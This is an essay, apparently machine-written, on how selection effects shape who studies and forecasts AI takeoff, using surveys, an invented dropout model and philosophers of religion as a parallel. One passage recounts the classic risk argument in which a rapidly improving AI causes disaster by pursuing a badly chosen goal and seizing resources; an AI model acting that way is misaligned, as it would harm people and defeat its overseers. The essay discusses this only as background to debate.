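# Selection effects on who studies and forecasts AI takeoff

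## Who gives opinions on AI takeoff, and what selection means

AI takeoff is the hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether it will happen and, if so, whether it will take months or decades. People who find a fast takeoff plausible have a reason to publish forecasts and to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, while those who find the idea far-fetched usually spend their careers on something else. The opinions that reach newspapers and governments may therefore differ from what informed people would think if everyone had studied the question. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or arguments observed are not a random sample of those of interest.

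The opposite selection may happen among economists and university researchers if those who take a fast takeoff seriously leave for AI companies or keep quiet about it.

### Takeoff, timelines and risk

A "fast" takeoff usually means one that lasts months or a few years, and a "slow" one many years or decades, but writers have never agreed on the units. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reserved "fast" for minutes, hours or days, according to an online glossary, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Tom Davidson's report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic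 value, to AI that could automate all of them. The same forecast can be fast by one definition and slow by another. For example, the economist Robin Hanson counts as an opponent of fast takeoff because he doubts that a single project would advance faster than the rest of the world, yet he has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, at an increasing rate. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how AI systems become good enough to do research, and a company can then run so many copies of them that its research workforce grows far beyond its human staff. That workforce builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Several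 things slow the loop: the easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more however clever the researchers are.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition in terms of algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. With the number of human researchers and the stock of computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1 percent. If the flow rises by exactly 1 percent, growth stays exponential, and if it rises by less, growth slows down. From data available in September 2026,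 they calculated that the loop would sustain itself once a one-point gain on an index of model capability raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9 percent and increasing. Chan and colleagues considered a later stage, when AI does all the research. They expect the pace of progress to increase tenfold within about a year and a half if the returns to research effort stay at the level estimated from historical data and nothing else slows progress. Informed people have plenty of room to disagree because the crucial quantities come from short data series and from conditions that do not exist yet.

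Explosive growth means economic growth many times faster than today's, often put at 30 percent a year or more. At that rate an economy doubles in under three years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. According to the literature review *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson's 2021 work asked whether growth would reach 30 percent by 2100. The takeoff glossary uses "no takeoff" for the view that growth will never get much above that rate. An intelligence explosion need not bring explosive growth. Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that becomes excellent at the narrow task of improving algorithms while its broader economic usefulness lags.

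Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a given level, not of how fast it advances afterwards. People easily confuse the two. In the post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the author admits to having long thought "slow takeoff" meant that advanced AI was a long way off. Risk is the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. It depends partly on takeoff speed, because a fast takeoff leaves little time to notice and repair mistakes, and partly on other things, such as whether developers can control what they build. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls the slogan "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad," which separates these hypotheses so that a person can accept the first and reject the rest.

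In an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra observes that people who worry little about catastrophe now often expect human-level AI within five or ten years. She suspects that they expect little to follow from it. In the fast takeoff she sketches, AI that has automated its own research becomes vastly superhuman within months, then produces centuries' worth of physical technology in months, weeks or days. In the slow one, further progress has to wait for robots and factories, so the same transformation takes some years. She thinks most sceptics hold a third view, in which automated science speeds research up modestly or just keeps it from stagnating. If she is right, people who agree on timelines can still disagree greatly about takeoff. This complicates the study of expert opinion, because much of the data concerns timelines or risk and bears on takeoff speed only indirectly.

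### Whose opinions reach the public

Five groups supply most of the views on AI takeoff that journalists and policymakers quote. AI safety researchers work at nonprofits, universities and AI companies. Staff of frontier AI companies build the most capable models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) counts xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier companies. Academic AI researchers know the technology, but most lack access to unreleased systems. Economists study growth and automation in general. Superforecasters are generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about politics and world events, and they claim no special knowledge of AI.

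How a study recruits people for these categories matters as much as the labels. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) drew its economists from people who had published on AI and the economy, speakers at major conferences on the subject, and faculty of the top 100 economics departments. Economists who have published on AI have already decided that it is worth their time, while a professor from a general faculty list may never have thought about it. The groups were also small. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, and 38 superforecasters, compared with 401 members of the public.

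The groups also overlap. The paper by Chan and colleagues has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as university computer scientists, a philosopher and the economist Anton Korinek, who lists affiliations with both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues are largely economists, but their lead author works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and partly funded the work. Counting such people as "economists" in one survey and "AI insiders" in another would change the averages of both.

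### Where selection acts

Selection can begin when a person enters a field. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an undated page by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI, argues that this affects forecasts of AI timelines. A person's forecast depends on their knowledge of AI and also on unrelated traits, such as general optimism about technology. Optimists are more likely to go into AI research, and even more likely to go into the part that aims at human-level machines, so the field ends up more optimistic than its knowledge alone would make it. Employers also select. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, reported that Anthropic asks job candidates a blunt question about money because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons. A company that turns away people who come mainly for the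 salary may unintentionally raise the share of its staff who believe that AI is about to transform the world.

The economist Philip Trammell points out that people who enter a field or come across a claim tend to stop studying it if they find the first arguments weak, so those who know the later arguments are mostly people the earlier ones convinced. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes him at length.

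Speaking publicly is a further filter, both on who speaks and on what they say. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes some months at the company in 2022 and 2023. Vendrov warns that his account leans towards emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembers them best and partly because telling them does not break the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he signed. People bound by such agreements would tend to withhold technical evidence about how fast the models were improving. Carlsmith showed his post about moving to Anthropic to the communications staff of both his old and his new employer before publishing it, though he stressed that he spoke only for himself.

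Finally, surveys and interviews only capture the views of people who agree to take part. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to talk about automated AI research and the intelligence explosion, and 25 agreed. If half of those invited took the idea seriously, and they were twice as likely as the rest to accept, two thirds of the participants would take it seriously. The actual ratio is unknown, and critics could instead have been keener to take part.

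Researchers add to this selection effect when they choose whom to interview. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview study, says that every respondent already accepted to some degree that AI could threaten human existence. The interviewers for AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* were instead looking for reasons for optimism. They talked to five researchers, including Christiano and Hanson, and all five seemed to expect a takeoff without sudden jumps. Someone who read only one of these projects would get a lopsided idea of what thoughtful people believe.

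### Why a gap between two groups is hard to read

The quantity of interest is informed opinion, meaning the distribution of views a representative group would hold if they had all studied the question in depth. AI Impacts uses the same idea when it compares experts with "random people who became well informed", as does Trammell when he imagines people chosen at random who have to hear out every argument. Informed opinion is hypothetical, but surveys can observe a gap between people who have studied the question and people who have not. At least five things can cause such a gap.

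On a question about capabilities rather than takeoff, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 percent of Anthropic's responding staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Selection would explain this gap if people who already expected rapid progress were the ones who applied for the jobs, and persuasion would explain it if staff arrived with ordinary expectations and changed them after working through good arguments that most adults have never heard. A third possible explanation is that staff have better knowledge, since they use models that the public has not seen. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that the main thing was first-hand experience of how fast the work had gone.

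Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and sceptical participants in the same interviews noted that companies which answer to investors gain from exaggerating what their systems can do. Social pressure can also affect either camp. Researchers said that company leaders encourage talk of self-improving AI, while a person who raises it at a university risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Financial incentives and social pressure may change what people believe, or only what they are willing to say.

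All five explanations can produce the same two percentages, but they have very different consequences. If knowledge or good arguments produced the gap, the general public would move towards the staff's view if it learned what the staff know. If selection produced the gap, the public would mostly keep its current view. If incentives or pressure produced it, the survey may not accurately record what the staff think.

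We can conclude little from the percentages, as a hypothetical example shows. Out of 100,000 graduates, 20,000 find a fast takeoff plausible before they have looked into it, and the research field has room for 50 of the graduates.

| | Selection only | Persuasion only |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants who already found it plausible | 40 (1 in 500 of such people) | 10 (1 in 2,000) |
| Entrants who did not | 10 (1 in 8,000) | 40 (1 in 2,000) |
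| Entrants who change their minds through study | 0 | 30 |
| Share of the field that finds it plausible | 80% | 80% |
| Share outside the field | about 20% | about 20% |
| Share if all 100,000 had studied it | 20% | 80% |

In both columns, a survey would find 80 percent in the field and 20 percent among everyone else, but informed opinion is 20 percent in one column and 80 percent in the other. To tell the columns apart, an investigator would need to know what the 50 thought before they entered the field, or get a fair sample of the others to study the question. Real fields surely combine the two, along with the remaining explanations. AI Impacts had the same difficulty when it found that groups of researchers differed on timelines. Selection could explain the differences, but AI Impacts could not rule out expertise.

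Selection into groups distorts the overall picture of opinion only when some groups are heard out of proportion to their size. Of the timeline surveys AI Impacts had on record, 80 percent targeted AI researchers or the subset working towards human-level AI. Similarly, a small field full of people who expect a fast takeoff can dominate published takeoff forecasts.

Selection has less effect outside the field, because when believers leave a large profession, the people who remain are only slightly more sceptical on average. In the invented case, the departure of 40 believers leaves the share of believers outside the field at almost exactly 20 percent. AI Impacts accordingly attributes most of the bias to the small, self-selected group. But newspapers quote the few economists or professors who have chosen to write about AI, not the average member of a profession. Those few can be as unrepresentative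 as any safety institute, especially where a discipline rewards doubt and makes enthusiasm embarrassing.

None of this shows that a selected group is wrong. The builders of the first aeroplanes were mostly people who thought heavier-than-air flight could work, and they were right, while the equally self-selected builders of perpetual-motion machines were wrong. Evidence of selection is a reason to give less weight to the number of people who hold a view, because when a field mostly attracts believers, each additional one adds little new information. It doesn't change the strength of the arguments for and against a fast takeoff.

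## How dropping out leaves mostly believers among those who study a claim

Believers in an unusual claim often ask sceptics whether they have engaged with the arguments. Trammell used that question as the title of a blog post about how unconvinced people drop out of studying a claim. His examples were the claims that AI safety research is the most valuable use of philanthropic money and that Sikhism is true. His model applies to any claim that few people hold and that takes several rounds of argument to defend, including the claim that AI takeoff will be fast.

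### Four rounds of argument

In the passage that Noosphere89 quotes, a person comes across the claim and hears a first round of arguments for it. She judges their strength with a random error that averages zero, so she may find a poor argument convincing or a good one weak. If the arguments seem too weak, she drops the subject. Otherwise, she tells the advocate her remaining objections and hears a second round of arguments in reply, and the process repeats.

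Trammell gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the model. In this example, 10,000 people hear up to four rounds, all with the same true strength. Each person's errors are independent across rounds and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. She stays as long as the apparent strength is above zero. If the true strength is -0.5, she needs a favourable error of more than 0.5 to stay, which happens 31 percent of the time. If it is +0.5, she stays 69 percent of the time. The last row of the table shows what would happen if everyone had to hear all four rounds and judged by the average impression.

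| | Weak claim (-0.5) | Strong claim (+0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Remain after round 1 | 3,085 | 6,915 |
| Remain after round 2 | 952 | 4,781 |
| Remain after round 3 | 294 | 3,306 |
| Remain after round 4 | 91 | 2,286 |
| Share of those remaining who believe | 100% | 100% |
| Share who would believe if everyone heard all four | 16% | 84% |

In both columns, everyone left at the end believes the claim, because everyone else has dropped out. We therefore can't tell from their agreement whether the claim is weak or strong. The share of the original audience that remains is informative, since it is 25 times larger for the strong claim, but nobody counts it. Counting believers isn't enough, because a weak claim that reached about 250,000 people would also end up with 2,286 believers.

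The figures also show when Trammell's title question is fair. For the strong claim, 7,714 people leave, and 6,127 of them would have come to believe it if they had heard all four rounds. For the weak claim, 9,909 people leave, and only 1,496 of them would have done so. An advocate who complains that the sceptics haven't heard the best arguments would therefore be mostly right about the strong claim and mostly wrong about the weak one, but equally sincere in both cases.

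If people judged each round without regard to their earlier impressions, the two claims could be told apart by surveying everyone who heard the fourth argument, including those who then left. Of these people, 31 percent would accept the weak claim and 69 percent the strong one. But in a comment on Noosphere89's post, Charlie Steiner suggested that people get fed up with a subject as a whole rather than with a particular argument. Suppose they keep a running total of their impressions and leave when it falls below zero. Then 1,063 people hear the fourth argument for the weak claim and 728 of them, or 68 percent, believe it at the end, though only 16 percent of a random audience would accept it after a full hearing. For the strong claim, the figure is 97 percent. Steiner thought his version would make little difference, and he is right about the main point, although the number of survivors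 now differs between the claims about eightfold instead of 25-fold.

### Long chains of plausible steps

Trammell thought the effect might be more disturbing when the case for a claim is a long chain of inferences, each plausible on its own. Suppose there are five steps, and 80 percent of the people who reach each step accept it. Of 10,000 people, 8,000 accept the first step, 6,400 the second, 5,120 the third, 4,096 the fourth and 3,277 the fifth, so about 67 percent have dropped out by the end.

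The case for a fast takeoff can take this form:

1. AI systems will become able to do AI research.
2. Companies will run enough copies of them to multiply the research workforce.
3. The extra effort will outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries.
4. Shortages of computing power and data will not hold the process back.
5. Improvement will continue far past human ability.

A sceptic who rejects the third step because she thinks the easy discoveries will run out finds that four fifths of the people who have considered that step disagree with her. Another sceptic, who accepts the third step but expects a shortage of computing power, also finds that four fifths of the people who have considered her objection disagree with her. The 3,277 believers are also the largest group that shares a view, since the next largest, those who reject the first step, has only 2,000 people. As Trammell puts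 it, the believers know that almost everyone who has heard the reply to a given sceptic's objection thinks the objection fails.

The believers may still be wrong. In collective choice theory, a "discursive dilemma" arises when each premise has majority support but a majority rejects the conclusion. If all five steps are true, each sceptic has made a mistake and the believers are right to feel secure. But if each step independently has a 20 percent chance of being false, the conclusion has only a 33 percent chance of being true. Believers who look at one objection at a time would feel equally secure in either case. They would learn more by estimating the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps hold, and multiplying the results. This can make the conclusion look too unlikely if several independent arguments lead to it, because a failed step in one leaves the others intact.

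### Testing the assumptions

The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent from round to round. Someone who distrusts forecasts of rapid growth will probably find every argument for a fast takeoff weaker than it is, and a technology enthusiast will find every one stronger. If half of the variance in the errors comes from a bias that each person keeps throughout, about 760 people remain after four rounds for the weak claim and about 3,990 for the strong one, a fivefold difference. If all of it does, the numbers are 3,085 and 6,915, and nobody leaves after the first round. So if temperament mattered a great deal, even the share of people who remain, which nobody counts, would be weaker evidence about the arguments. But the dropouts would have missed less by leaving, because people biased against the claim would have rejected the later arguments too.

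Continuing takes effort, because the later arguments about takeoff involve technical papers and economic models, and it can also carry the risk of looking like a crackpot that the academic researchers described. Suppose people therefore go on only if the apparent strength of each round exceeds 1 instead of 0. The strong claim then keeps 91 people out of 10,000, the same number the weak claim kept when the threshold was 0. The number of people who remain therefore can't show how strong a claim is unless we also know how much effort and risk they accepted to stay. Salaries and fellowships can have the opposite effect, keeping people in a field who find its central claim unconvincing, so that those who remain no longer all agree.

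Some people stay because they disagree. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 stay for all four rounds whatever they think, perhaps because they review such work for a living, and judge by the average like everyone else. Of the people present at the end, 42 percent believe the weak claim and 99 percent believe the strong one. A fairly small number of committed critics is therefore enough to make agreement informative again. But the critics have to be open to persuasion, because if all 200 had made up their minds in advance, they would add the same number of sceptics for both claims.

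Advocates can also drive critics away. Noosphere89 reproduces an exchange in which the writer 1a3orn compares some movements to an advance-fee scam. The implausible parts of the scam's story make doubters leave early, so the swindler spends time only on people who are likely to pay. Similarly, a belief system with some obviously bad claims near the beginning would face fewer objections to its later ones. A leader who is rude to critics gets the same benefit, because fewer people read the work closely, and the leader can then point out that nobody has refuted it. In the example above, a leader whose manner drove out the 200 critics would raise agreement on the weak claim from 42 percent to 100 percent without improving any of the arguments. 1a3orn added that nobody needs to intend this, since belief systems that happen to repel their critics would tend to survive. The critics who leave also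 write fewer rebuttals, so the published arguments become lopsided.

Another commenter, Raemon, replied that people can judge the critics by the quality of what they write. For a while Raemon did not fully accept the arguments about AI risk, since a clever arguer could make a complicated case sound convincing even if it were false. Over four years Raemon read the replies, including some by Robin Hanson, and concluded that the critics had not understood or addressed the main points. This is better evidence than a head count because it concerns the content of the arguments. But under Trammell's model, much the same would happen even if the claim were false, because people who leave after the first round write objections to that round, and a reader who knows rounds two to four will think they have missed the point. The critics worth examining are the few who reached the end and still disagreed.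 Raemon says that such critics now exist and engage with most of the real points, but finds that their objections do not add up to a case against AI being extremely risky, though some might change the best response.

Noosphere89 grants that poor criticism of a claim is some evidence for it, but thinks the selection is too strong for anyone to learn much from poor criticism. Differences in ability make matters worse. If a few people are far better than everyone else at drawing conclusions from thin evidence, a small group with a strange belief might be the first to understand something, and outsiders would struggle to tell that group from one misled by selection. This defence of small groups may be weaker for AI. Noosphere89 quotes a speaker who expects ability to matter less in machine learning than in theoretical physics or pure mathematics, because experiment and engineering have contributed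 so much to machine learning.

### Philosophers of religion

Researchers have measured how the beliefs of philosophers of religion differ from those of other philosophers, and have also asked these specialists what they used to believe. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers, 72.3 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 11.6 percent of the rest. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, lists these figures along with two later surveys that found similar gaps. The 2009 survey included only 47 of these specialists, but a larger repeat in 2020 found the same pattern. According to the blog essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, about 67 percent of all respondents in 2020 favoured atheism, while 69.5 percent of philosophers of religion favoured theism.

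The essay argues that atheists cannot claim victory by citing philosophers in general, because the specialists are the relevant experts. Adriano Mannino had earlier contrasted two explanations for the specialists' theism. They may believe because of their expert knowledge, or there may be a selection bias in which people become philosophers of religion because they already believe. Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8* quotes his analysis at length. The same two hypotheses could explain why AI safety researchers expect a faster takeoff than other people do.

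De Cruz analysed answers from 139 philosophers of religion who volunteered through a mailing list and philosophy blogs. When she asked why they had chosen the field, 43.9 percent mentioned a religious upbringing, their religious identity or a religious experience, and 33.1 percent mentioned philosophical interest. Many described their work as a way of understanding a faith they already had. Only 7.2 percent said they wanted to spread or defend their religion.

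Their changes of belief are more informative, but two readers drew opposite conclusions from them. In De Cruz's sample, 17 people had moved from religious belief to unbelief and 13 had moved the other way. Mannino saw a similar imbalance in an earlier set of her data, with 11.8 percent moving to atheism or agnosticism and 8.1 percent to theism. He concluded that the field must have been even more theistic before its members studied the arguments, and that selection explained the gap. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, replied that a field with many more theists will produce more people who leave theism. He divided the 17 by the sample's 85 theists and the 13 by its 33 atheists and agnostics, and got 20 percent and 39 percent. On his reading, philosophers of religion are nearly twice as likely to move towards theism as away from it.

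Rasmussen is right to compare rates, but he divided by the wrong numbers. He used the 85 and the 33 people who hold each position now, when he should have used the number who started on each side. De Cruz's paper reports that 11 of the 85 current theists were once atheists or agnostics, and that 12 of the 33 current atheists and agnostics were once believers. So 86 of these 118 people started as believers and 32 as non-believers. About 14 percent of the initial believers lost their belief, and about 34 percent of the initial non-believers became believers. The correction slightly strengthens Rasmussen's conclusion.

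Mannino's main conclusion also holds. The share of believers in this group was 73 percent at the start and is 72 percent now. A larger fraction of nonbelievers than believers changed their minds, but there were fewer nonbelievers to begin with, so the two shifts nearly cancelled out. Since study hardly changed the share of believers, nearly all of the gap between these philosophers and their colleagues comes from who entered the field.

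That does not settle what informed opinion would be. In 2009, 11.6 percent of philosophers outside the field were theists. If they studied it and changed their minds at the same rates, that share would rise to about 40 percent. The estimate is based on 11 converts, and non-believers who choose to spend their careers on religion are probably more open to it than those who stay away. Still, it shows that selection can account for almost all of the difference between two groups even when study would persuade many of the people who never entered the field.

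The data have other weaknesses. De Cruz relied on what people remembered about their earlier beliefs, and many who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they were specialists. More than a fifth gave histories too complicated to fit her categories. She also surveyed only people who were still in the field, so if philosophers who lose their faith tend to move on to other subjects, her figures understate how often study leads to unbelief. They may have reasons to leave. Draper and Nichols, in *Diagnosing bias in philosophy of religion*, complain that colleagues often dismiss a position just because it conflicts with scripture, which would discourage a sceptic from staying to argue.

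De Cruz does not think that self-selection alone gives philosophers a reason to revise their views. If a Christian learns that his upbringing motivated him to take up the subject, that does not show that his reasoning is unreliable. But she warns that people whose colleagues agree with them can mistake this local agreement for a wider consensus.

The parallel with takeoff research is imperfect because many people are raised as theists, but hardly anyone is raised to expect a fast takeoff. A researcher who held that view before joining the field may well have got it from the same arguments the field studies. If so, asking researchers what they believed when they joined would count some early persuasion as selection. The remaining test is to have a fair sample of outsiders study the question.

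Vael Gates came closer to doing this than most, though the subject was AI risk rather than takeoff speed. The website *Interviews* presents 97 conversations that Gates held with AI researchers in February and March 2022, 92 of them with people chosen at random from those who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. Gates put the main arguments to researchers who might never have looked for them. But some filtering still happened during the conversations. To avoid frustrating participants who had rejected the earlier arguments or thought that advanced AI would never arrive, Gates was less likely to ask them about their interest in working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. Thirteen people expressed some interest, which is 24 percent of the 55 whose answers were recorded and 13 percent of all 97.

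## Which arguments get written down, and by whom

Most people who want to know whether AI takeoff will be fast start by reading about it, and the arguments they find depend on who chose to write. If unconvinced people stop studying the question early, as in Trammell's model, readers may find many careful arguments for a fast takeoff and few careful replies, even if good replies exist.

### Why researchers left their objections unwritten

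Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an insider's account of which arguments get written down, and by whom, in the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He discussed the case that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Bostrom made that case in *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has made it too. In the classic version, somebody builds a machine about as capable as a person, the machine rapidly becomes far more capable, and it then causes a disaster by pursuing a badly chosen goal. A fast takeoff is one premise of this argument, so a critic can reject the conclusion without taking a view on takeoff.

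Garfinkel said that a large fraction of the machine learning researchers who came across these arguments rejected them, though quite a few found them worrying. Those who rejected them seldom wrote detailed rebuttals. They disliked the thought experiments, such as a machine that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips, which even the proponents called unrealistic. They also noticed that Bostrom's book hardly discussed machine learning. Garfinkel recalled about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward that researchers were using to build advanced systems. Some also reasoned that engineers usually fix dangerous faults because nobody wants, for example, a bridge that falls down.

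These are reasons to start out sceptical, but they don't identify a false premise or a missing step in the argument. Garfinkel did not blame busy researchers who heard the argument, suspected a flaw and went back to work. He also didn't blame believers who had looked hard for the flaw, failed to find it and gave little weight to people who hadn't looked. He was less forgiving of critics who published confident opinion pieces without first learning the arguments. If he is right, both sides can behave reasonably, and an outsider may still find almost nothing written by the sceptics.

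Even people who cared about the subject wrote few critiques. Garfinkel thought that many felt too inexpert to object, or assumed that somebody had already filled the gap in a private document. Others saw how widely their colleagues accepted the arguments and concluded that someone must have checked them thoroughly. Vague concepts such as "intelligence" and "goals" also made critiques harder to write, because a reader can sense a mistake without being able to locate it. Garfinkel compared this to Zeno's argument that motion is impossible. Everyone knew the conclusion was false, but Garfinkel said that nobody clearly explained the error until about 1900.

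Little of the case for a sudden takeoff was written down. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he knew of a 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson and a few paragraphs scattered across white papers. He could not recall anything in *Superintelligence* that directly argued that human-level AI would arrive abruptly, rather than AI gradually taking on more tasks. He had picked up most of the reasoning in conversation. Without a fuller version to assess, he relied on the fact that technologies generally improve continuously, and put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10 percent. He gave at least a one in three chance that the world would eventually change radically faster than it does now. If it did, he thought it less than 5 percent likely that the transition would take two years or less. He stressed that he had little basis for any of these numbers.

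Some readers told Garfinkel that he was wrong to discount arguments just because nobody had written them up. They had a point, since his own complaint about the critics was that they might have good objections that had not been written down. A believer who replied to the interview in a video complained that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked did not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the 2008 debate. Such disputes are predictable when one side makes its case mainly in conversation.

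Garfinkel posted *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* shortly after the interview came out. He thought many people in his circle had become less inclined to expect a sudden takeoff over the previous two or three years, partly because of Christiano's 2018 post. He saw no clear reason why that post couldn't have appeared in the mid-2000s, and Hanson and Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, had written good critiques long before Christiano's. This is evidence that the supply of written arguments on takeoff depended on who had the time and inclination to write, not just on what people could have known.

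Another participant in the discussion thought that most people held much the same views as in 2017, and that the average had moved because younger researchers who tended to agree with Christiano had joined. The participant first attributed the newcomers' agreement to their training in machine learning. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers named as an example, replied that he and the others had come from different fields and had chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. So what a field publishes about takeoff can change because new people join, and they may have chosen their specialty because of their opinions.

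Believers also leave arguments unwritten. One reader told Garfinkel they wanted to write the case for a sudden emergence of advanced AI but thought other work mattered more. The piece still did not exist when somebody asked about it later.

### An imbalance of effort

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) argued that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about advanced AI, while no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments. He was objecting to people who put the chance of catastrophe at 70 or 80 percent or higher. His own estimate was around 10 percent.

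Sempere quoted a discussion among members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belonged to. One member pointed out that Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists all sincerely feel that they win the argument, because they have answers to every common objection, while their opponents have never heard the best objections to their own position. Far more people defend Christianity full time than attack it full time, so even a fair-minded reader will find the published defences more impressive. The forecaster granted that a true theory can also have this advantage, and recalled that defenders of evolution had built up a similar stock of replies to creationists. A reader should therefore be less impressed when one side's writing seems clearly better, though the imbalance is not evidence that the side's claim is false.

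The forecasters also explained why the best sceptical case might not exist yet. A person who hears about AI risk and thinks it must be below one in a million will normally work on something else. If pressed for reasons, she would probably give weak ones that believers answered long ago, though she might produce a case as good as theirs if she had to spend years on the question.

Sempere noticed that some advocates said each newcomer had their own reasons for disagreeing, which could be overcome only one person at a time. He thought this was how the side with the weaker overall case could win every conversation. Suppose believers share 50 good arguments, and each of five sceptics has 20 that none of the others has thought of. The believers win each conversation by 50 to 20, although the sceptics have 100 arguments between them. For the sceptics to win, somebody would have to collect their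 arguments in one place, and none of them has a reason to do so.

He also observed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often come to think the risk is higher, and he blamed social pressure. But newcomers also hear more of the arguments, so persuasion could explain the change just as well.

Sempere's argument about risk applies less strongly to takeoff, so the shortage of sceptical writing should be smaller on takeoff than on risk. People who find self-improving AI absurd do have little reason to write about it, and the same is true of extinction. But people who expect a slow takeoff may well join the field of AI safety, as Christiano and Garfinkel did, whereas people who think AI is harmless rarely will. The field has therefore long employed people with the time and knowledge to argue against a fast takeoff. Growth economists can also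 apply their existing models to the question without joining the field.

### Do true claims simply attract more arguments?

The longest reply to Sempere came from a commenter who worked on research communications at MIRI. The commenter pointed out that if the arguments for AI risk were visibly correct, people would accept and repeat them, and there would be many such arguments. We therefore can't tell from their number alone whether selection or truth produced them. Machine learning researchers also greatly outnumber people who work on AI risk, and have a strong incentive to argue that their own work is safe. The commenter guessed that more effort had gone into arguing against the risk than for it, but that this effort was shallow, producing objections good enough for an office conversation or a newspaper column rather than the kind a person finds by working on a problem full time.

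The commenter added that imbalance matters less as a debate gets older. Even if believers put in ten times the effort, their thousandth argument adds much less than their tenth. To see when this holds, suppose there are 20 sound arguments for a claim and 40 against it, all equally important, and one person working full-time for a year finds a tenth of the arguments not yet found on their side.

| | For | Against |
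|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments that exist | 20 | 40 |
| Found after 30 years of work for and 3 against | 19 | 11 |
| Found after 300 years of work for and 30 against | 20 | 38 |

Believers work ten times as hard in both cases, but the literature misleads readers only in the first. The difference is how much serious work the neglected side has done in total. If the MIRI commenter is right that sceptical effort has been plentiful but shallow, the debate may still resemble the first case, because a hundred columnists who each spend an afternoon on the question will mostly find the same few objections. Counting arguments is a poor guide anyway. *Against Doom and Pause AI*, an online list of sceptical essays, tries to leave out any that overlap much, on the ground that having many arguments is no merit in itself.

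In reply, Sempere observed that MIRI paid someone to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to say that MIRI was wrong. The commenter pointed out that MIRI's own staff had produced a list of reasons to worry less, and another reader answered that this was one post beside a large body of warnings. The commenter then complained that nobody can make a credible case for high risk if critics treat a long list of dangers as a sign of bias and a balanced list as a sign that the writer can't really be so worried. Sempere said that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding anything, and that medieval philosophers had produced many proofs of God without a conspiracy.

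According to the commenter, MIRI began with the aim of building advanced AI as quickly as possible, and Yudkowsky came to fear the technology only after examining his assumption that it would turn out well. Peter Thiel, MIRI's first big donor, stopped giving when he found the staff too gloomy. People who change their minds against their own interest were evidently not selected for the view they end up with, so this history counts against the idea that MIRI's pessimism about the risks of AI came from whom it attracted. But people who set out to build advanced AI because it would transform the world already expected it to become extremely powerful. Selection may well explain that belief, which is closer to the question of takeoff.

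An investigator could separate the two explanations by paying able sceptics to work on the question for years, as some funders have tried to do with prizes and commissioned criticism. If selection explains the imbalance, these sceptics should find objections that believers can't easily answer. If the arguments for a fast takeoff are simply better, the sceptics should mostly rediscover old objections or change their minds. The investigator could also follow insiders who carefully re-examine the case. Garfinkel became interested in AI because *Superintelligence* convinced him, and after studying its arguments he lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction-level accidents roughly tenfold. One person proves little, particularly since others have moved the opposite way, but believers who go on to study the subject for years are useful to follow because they didn't drop out early.

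### The sceptical case at length

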